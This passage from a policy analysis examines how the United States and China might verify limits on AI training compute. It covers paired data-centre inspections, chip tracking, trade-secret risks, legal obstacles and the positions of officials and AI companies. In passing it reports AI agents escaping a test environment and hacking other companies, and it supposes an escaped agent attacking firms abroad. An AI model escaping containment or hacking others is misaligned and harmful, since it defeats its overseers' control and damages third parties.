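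These estimates assume a large, deliberate effort, which does not seem to have started. The technical work from 2026 consists of simulations, laboratory tests and designs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could gain experience by first developing such checks for export enforcement. That might help them learn to verify chip locations and counts, but it would not test whether American companies could tolerate the checks unless American sites took part.

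### The same check in Virginia and Guizhou

Suppose that Washington and Beijing agreed to limit training runs to 10^26 operations and tried out the checks on two data centres, one in Virginia and one in Guizhou, in south-west China. Each has 20,000 chips of the kind described above. Combining the three schemes, the trial might work like this:

| Step | Virginia | Guizhou |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the chips and their work | The American owner, through Washington | The Chinese owner, through Beijing |
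| Who counts the chips | Chinese inspectors, with American escorts | American inspectors, with Chinese escorts |
| Who designs the meter and network devices | Both governments, using one published design | The same |
| Who installs them | American technicians, while Chinese inspectors watch and add seals | Chinese technicians, while American inspectors watch and add seals |
| Who keeps the readable records | The American owner | The Chinese owner |
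| Who analyses the readings and records | Software that both governments approved, at a shared site in a third country | The same |
| What both governments receive | The chip count, a pass or fail, and the share of chip time that the owner could not account for | The same |

Over 90 days, each site could perform up to 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the American owner accounts for 90 per cent of that, mostly as inference, and when the shared site reruns a sample of the work, the results match the records. The remaining 10 per cent is 1.6 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of the limit, so the site passes. Beijing does not learn which models the company ran or who its customers were.

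If a 10 per cent gap continued, however, the unexplained chip time could add up to a forbidden training run in about 19 months. Seven sites with the same gap could reach that total in 90 days by working together. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of distributed training and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The governments would therefore have to add up the gaps over time and across sites, which they could not do if they inspected only one site each.

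The same procedure in both countries would burden the United States more, because it has many more large data centres and would have to admit more inspectors and explain more chip time. Washington could reasonably call that unequal. Beijing could answer that the United States should account for more because it has the most compute.

### Model weights and trade secrets

The most valuable thing in a data centre may be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. American companies would also want to protect their training methods and their customers' data.

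Chip counts and building-level power meters expose little secret information. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that someone taking 1,000 power readings a second from a chip could extract data from it, even with confidential computing switched on. They do not think combined readings from many chips pose the same danger. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose needs only two readings a second for a whole building, while Gargiulo's probe takes 10 million a second from a single chip. The building meter would therefore give a spy much less data, and inspectors would find it easier to guard.

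Network devices and re-running pose a more serious risk, because they handle the data itself. Baker and colleagues would keep the devices off the internet, have both sides examine them, and physically limit how much information could leave. A pass-or-fail result is too small to contain a model. Harack and colleagues describe a stronger safeguard, in which each government holds one of two keys to the encrypted results, so neither can read them alone. But Beijing could then delay an American company's new model by withholding its key. American companies would probably prefer a check that reported only the result.

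Some disputes may need human judgement, and inspectors will remember what they see. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms, so companies in both countries have accepted something similar. Harack and colleagues would restrict inspectors according to the sensitivity of what they saw. A moderate restriction would ban them from working for any government or major AI company for several years. At the extreme, inspectors might live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks, though Harack and colleagues think this would rarely be workable. Inspectors could also be limited to reporting yes or no on each question.

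These measures would not make the secrets safe. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state. The devices used for checking would give attackers new ways in, and the shared data centre would hold valuable records from both sides. But if Chinese spies can already break into American data centres, the checks would add less risk than they seem to, and preparing for them might force companies to improve their security.

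### Military and classified compute

Military data centres are harder to open to inspectors, since their location can be as sensitive as their work. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in a shipping container. Both governments would inspect and seal it at a shared facility, and the owner would then move it to a secret location. The container would keep sending encrypted evidence that its chips were following the rules and that nobody had opened it. If the evidence stopped for too long, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

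They call this idea speculative and describe a way to defeat it. The other government could set off a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse, see when it appeared in the container's sensor readings, and repeat this from several places to work out where the container was. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. Broken chips would be another problem, because nobody could repair them without opening the container.

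A small exemption might be easier to negotiate. By the earlier arithmetic, a military site with 1,000 chips would need over three years to reach 10^26 operations, even at full speed. Each government could exclude a few such sites without putting a training limit at much risk, provided the sites could not work together. The exemption would have to shrink as better training methods let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. It would not limit what the military did with models it already had. A large military data centre would still need proper checks.

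### Searching private property

Companies own most American AI data centres, so an agreement between governments would not be enough to give inspectors access. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial barriers out of their analysis but warn that these may matter before the technical limits do.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if an owner refused to let them in. Treaty inspections are still possible under this rule. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how officials can get a warrant when a company does not consent, and Congress could pass a similar law for data centres.

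Contracts may be less of an obstacle than the Constitution. Cloud companies promise to keep their customers' data confidential, but their contracts often allow disclosures that the law requires. That exception would help if a law required inspections, but not if companies only pledged to allow them. Checks that kept customers' data from inspectors would also be less likely to breach the contracts.

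An American company could still challenge an inspection in court, while a Chinese company would have much less chance of resisting an order from Beijing. The same treaty clause might therefore take effect sooner in Guizhou than in Virginia, though Beijing could stop the inspection, as it did when it allowed no American export checks for over two years before October 2022. Chinese officials might suspect that an American company's lawsuit was a delaying tactic, even if the American government wanted the company to comply.

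### Data centres that nobody declares

A government that wanted to cheat could avoid the declared sites and use hidden data centres. These may be the weakest part of a system of checks. Baker and colleagues point out that such a system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will look for that part.

Satellites are much less reliable at spotting data centres below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre of this size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The study they rely on used a classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

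Electricity records have a similar weakness. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and many ordinary businesses use that much power. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their figures also assume that nobody is hiding a data centre. If a government tried to, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

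A hidden site with 10,000 of the chips in the example above could reach 10^26 operations in about four months at full speed. Satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites close to this size, so a government might miss one that could break the limit within a year. Sites too small to break the limit could also matter, because researchers there could develop better training methods for later use, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether states could hide enough compute under the sea to train the most advanced models.

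Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for data centres. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, governments would have to search only for the chips that already existed when the agreement began. It helps that few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. But China would have to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips, and the United States would need the cooperation of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

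Each side would have reason to doubt the other's first declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million chips worldwide cannot be traced to any owner. They also say the public count of large data centres probably omits some in China. American sites leave more public evidence, so Beijing could probably find most of the large ones, but it would then have the bigger job of checking what they were doing.

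## Would Washington accept checks on its own compute?

Washington is unlikely to let Chinese or international inspectors into American data centres soon. In late 2026 President Trump and his officials were willing to discuss AI accidents and military uses with Beijing, but they wanted American companies to keep their lead. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the government to help create ways to slow AI development. Such methods would probably have to work on American compute too if they were to be any use against a rival.

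### Who wants limits, and who would let China check them

Trump has said different things about limits on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.) But in November, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. On 20 November he announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or how they would apply.

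His officials treat a lead over China as the country's main protection. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the AI talks with Beijing, said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In November he said American laboratories must keep their lead through constant innovation and access to the best chips, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). Equal limits on training would shrink that lead or stop it growing, so Bessent would have reason to object to them even if the checks worked perfectly.

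Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he did so, more of the world's compute would end up in the United States, where the export checks do not apply. But four months earlier, his administration had given eight American companies licence-free access to chips for data centres in the United Arab Emirates, so the remark may not become policy.

In Congress, tighter control of China has far more support than mutual limits. The Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, also want stricter technology export controls after the Nvidia scandal, according to a CNN report republished by HeadTopics as *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. An American ban would not require Chinese inspectors, but if its supporters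 wanted China to stop as well, they would need a way to verify that it had, and Beijing would want the same assurance about American laboratories.

The employees' letter came out in July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The letter had 1,224 signatories, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, stresses that they asked for mechanisms, not an immediate slowdown. After the hacking, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

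Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as banks sometimes do with resident supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, which shows that a laboratory can tolerate outsiders, but Beijing would have no say in choosing them and no right to their findings.

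By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described that last step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would have to accept shared safety rules without getting the best chips. Amodei can argue that the American lead gives the United States room to slow down, but that lead is Beijing's main reason to distrust the offer.

None of these statements explicitly accepts Chinese or international checks on American data centres. Of the industry views, the letter comes closest. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, on the Substack newsletter amodo, goes further, arguing that verification would let both countries slow down without trusting each other. The clearest acceptance is in a draft treaty from outside government and the companies, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

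### What the US–China dialogue has covered

The current talks began with the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An earlier attempt, which began when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, ended after the US presidency changed hands.

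In mid-September Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). The United States and China then held AI talks during their trade consultations, and the Chinese summary calls the exchanges candid and constructive (China Daily 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Later that week he and Xi agreed in Washington to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

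Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, the week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". Chinese accounts of the meeting used "reciprocity" too, but as a general principle for relations between the two countries, and neither side seems to have applied the word to inspections.

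After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An inspector would be very unlikely to be allowed into a rival's command centre to see who gave an order. Reports of the summit do not describe a separate session of the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", so it is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the exchange promised by November.

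Chip controls did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese summary, although the American rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day of the meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The leaders may have discussed them in private. Bessent treated the controls as settled American policy, telling CNBC the next day that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

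None of the published accounts of these meetings mentions checks on compute. The incident channel could still be valuable, since an AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory could attack Chinese companies too. But each government would decide what to report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by its advisers, states that self-reporting by developers does not remove the need for external verification, and the same is true of self-reporting by governments.

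Another obstacle, according to Asia Society, is that neither government has an institution able to run a serious exchange. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with the laboratories and cannot stop a release. The White House pushed out the center's new director in April 2026 after four days. Security agencies have more authority but less experience with such tests. China also lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years. It would start with narrow measures on risks both sides recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not produce a single arms-control treaty.

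This shortage of expertise would be less of a problem for chip checks. The Commerce Department's export-control office has arranged visits with Chinese ministries since 1998, and counting chips is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. But the office's experience is in organising American visits to China. Someone in Washington would still need the authority and political backing to bring Chinese officials to a data centre in Virginia.

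Beijing could press for that. China's exports of rare earths to the United States were still about 75 per cent below their level before it imposed controls, according to figures from the think tank CSIS in the CNN report. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Judging by its past demands, though, Beijing would sooner use its bargaining power to seek lower tariffs and easier access to chips.

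### A treaty that would open both countries

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, proposes the same limits and checks for the United States and China. They want to stop companies from building AI much more capable than humans until someone knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The two countries would form an executive council, which others could join later, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Each country could also try to verify the other's compliance on its own.

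The draft sorts training runs by the total number of operations:

- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

These limits would be strict enough to ban training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. At 10^15 operations per second each, 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

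The low ceiling makes the checks much more intrusive than in the trial in Virginia and Guizhou described earlier, which assumed a limit of 10^26. A site with 20,000 chips could reach 10^24 operations in 14 hours. If its owner could not account for a tenth of its chip time, the unexplained part could hide a forbidden run in under six days, so inspectors could not rely on adding up unexplained time every few months. That is a good reason for the draft to start with continuous physical access to the chips, until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitors that would let inspectors visit less often.

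The draft would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the checks easier to evade, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Inspectors would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers. American researchers would probably challenge such a ban in court. Members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, pressure them with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and his colleagues think members would have to do this because a pause by the United States and China alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

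They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and some of the benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist.

The main objections in Washington apply to the goal of a halt as well as to the inspections. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He was rejecting pauses in general, and the MIRI researchers would answer that a monitored halt in both countries is meant to stop China too. Bessent's case for keeping the American lead is harder to reconcile with the draft, because a halt would keep American companies from turning that lead into better models. Ansari's call for a ban is close to the draft's goal, though she may not support its inspections.

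Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. The MIRI researchers argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. In the example from Aarne and Petrie discussed earlier, a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race would refuse equal terms unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent. So an American president could accept the 10 per cent figure and still refuse to sign. To sign, he would have to consider a catastrophe much worse than defeat, as the MIRI researchers do, or doubt that the United States would win.

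China would have its own objections, since it would have to let foreign inspectors watch its largest data centres and record the chips leaving its factories. But the agreement would also stop the United States, which is ahead. MIRI researchers estimated that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. On these terms China might have more reason to sign than the United States.

### Steps short of a treaty

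Smaller steps could test whether either side would tolerate shared checks. The steps below draw on the earlier cases, and what each side would gain or risk from them is a matter of judgement.

Congress could start by requiring the same verification feature in chips sold at home and abroad. China would receive no data from American data centres, but the feature would look less like a weapon because a hidden flaw in it would endanger American banks and hospitals too. A buyer in Malaysia could check that its chip's signed firmware measurements matched those of a chip in Virginia. American data-centre owners would pay for checks that they now avoid, and one bug could expose every site at once. A later administration could defeat the purpose by sending stricter software only to exported chips. Matching firmware also cannot show that the seller will send both chips the same commands.

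Letting buyers audit the device, as described earlier, would more directly address what China's internet regulator asked of Nvidia in 2025. But Washington would risk showing a potential cheat how to defeat the checks, and Nvidia would risk exposing its trade secrets. Auditors would have to return after every significant update, and the arrangement could easily break down over one that Nvidia wanted to issue urgently. It could also break down if auditors found a real flaw and Beijing published it before Nvidia could fix it. Malaysia or the UAE may be a more realistic place to start than China, which is buying almost none of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

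Replacing Nvidia's server with one run by a neutral body is harder, because the two governments would first have to agree on who was neutral. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei, proposes a United Nations process on verification and a certifying authority whose legitimacy does not depend on one coalition. For chip exports, such a body could collect the timed replies and tell Washington only whether a chip had passed. Beijing would gain some protection for location data, while American investigators would lose details that help them follow smugglers. The body would also need its own way to learn which chips existed. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so its records would be a good start, though chips made in China would need a separate list. Trump's dislike of "globalist regulation" is an obvious threat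 to the idea. Another is an American subpoena for the raw data, which is a reason to base the body outside the United States.

The United States could also open a few of its own sites voluntarily, as it offered to do with civil reactors in 1967. Washington could choose commercial data centres with no military work, so it would risk little beyond spying at those sites. Beijing would learn little too, because three sites with 20,000 chips each would hold under 0.4 per cent of the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI has traced to companies. Still, American owners would find out what an inspection cost them, and Chinese officials would see whether the meters and seals worked. A company might pull out after a leak, or Beijing might dismiss the visits as a show.

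Matched pairs of data centres would come closest to reciprocal verification. One American and one Chinese site would face the same checks, as in the Virginia and Guizhou trial, and either government could suspend its visits if the other did. Beijing would get evidence for the first time about what an American data centre was computing, but Washington would risk letting Chinese inspectors learn about the defences of a working site. A spying accusation would probably end the arrangement, as one ended the exchanges between weapons laboratories in the 1990s. The scandal that forced out Nvidia's chief executive has made such accusations easier to believe.

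The two governments could also disagree over what counts as a match. A site with 20,000 chips holds 1.8 per cent of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch attributes to China, but only 0.13 per cent of the 15.7 million traced to companies elsewhere, most of them probably American. If each side opened one such site, China would reveal a share about 14 times as large. Beijing might therefore ask for matches in proportion to each country's total, with up to 14 American sites for every Chinese one. Washington would object that it was being inspected 14 times as often for the same activity. Opening one site each would be a sensible trial, but the governments would have to agree on the ratio before they used paired sites to enforce a limit.

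### If China sold the chips

Trump defended selling older chips to China by saying "China makes chips too". Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind. Even so, Huawei might sell AI chips to a cloud company in Malaysia, and Beijing would then have to decide whether to attach checks.

At first, Beijing would probably see little reason to track the chips it sells. A seller with weaker chips could win customers by promising not to track them, and Beijing would have less to fear from diversion, since American companies already have better chips. It might still want to keep its chips away from foreign intelligence services that would take them apart. If Chinese chips became the best available, Beijing's interests would be closer to Washington's today. China restricts exports of rare earths, where it dominates supply, so its objections to American export controls are a poor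 guide to how it would behave as the leading chip seller.

Buyers might ask Huawei for the same assurances that China's regulator wanted from Nvidia. Huawei already lets some governments inspect sensitive source code, so it might accept an audit of the device. Malaysian inspectors would be much less likely to get into a data centre in Guizhou. Beijing has tightly restricted even American export-control visits, and it is unlikely to give a customer more access.

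Washington would face a harder test if American companies wanted to buy Chinese chips that reported their location to a server in Shenzhen. American officials would almost certainly ban the chips, for much the same reasons China's security ministry gave when it warned people about foreign chips. They could fairly say that any buyer may refuse a sale, but they would then have to accept that Chinese objections to Fleet Intelligence might be sincere as well as convenient.

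Competition between the United States and China to sell AI chips could weaken checks on buyers and strengthen the case for a waiver from the Chip Security Act. The two governments could avoid that by agreeing to put the same location check on all the AI chips they export, perhaps with a shared body to read the results. Neither would have to open its own data centres to inspection. They would face equal terms as sellers, but a buyer such as Malaysia would have two foreign governments checking its chips and no right to check theirs.
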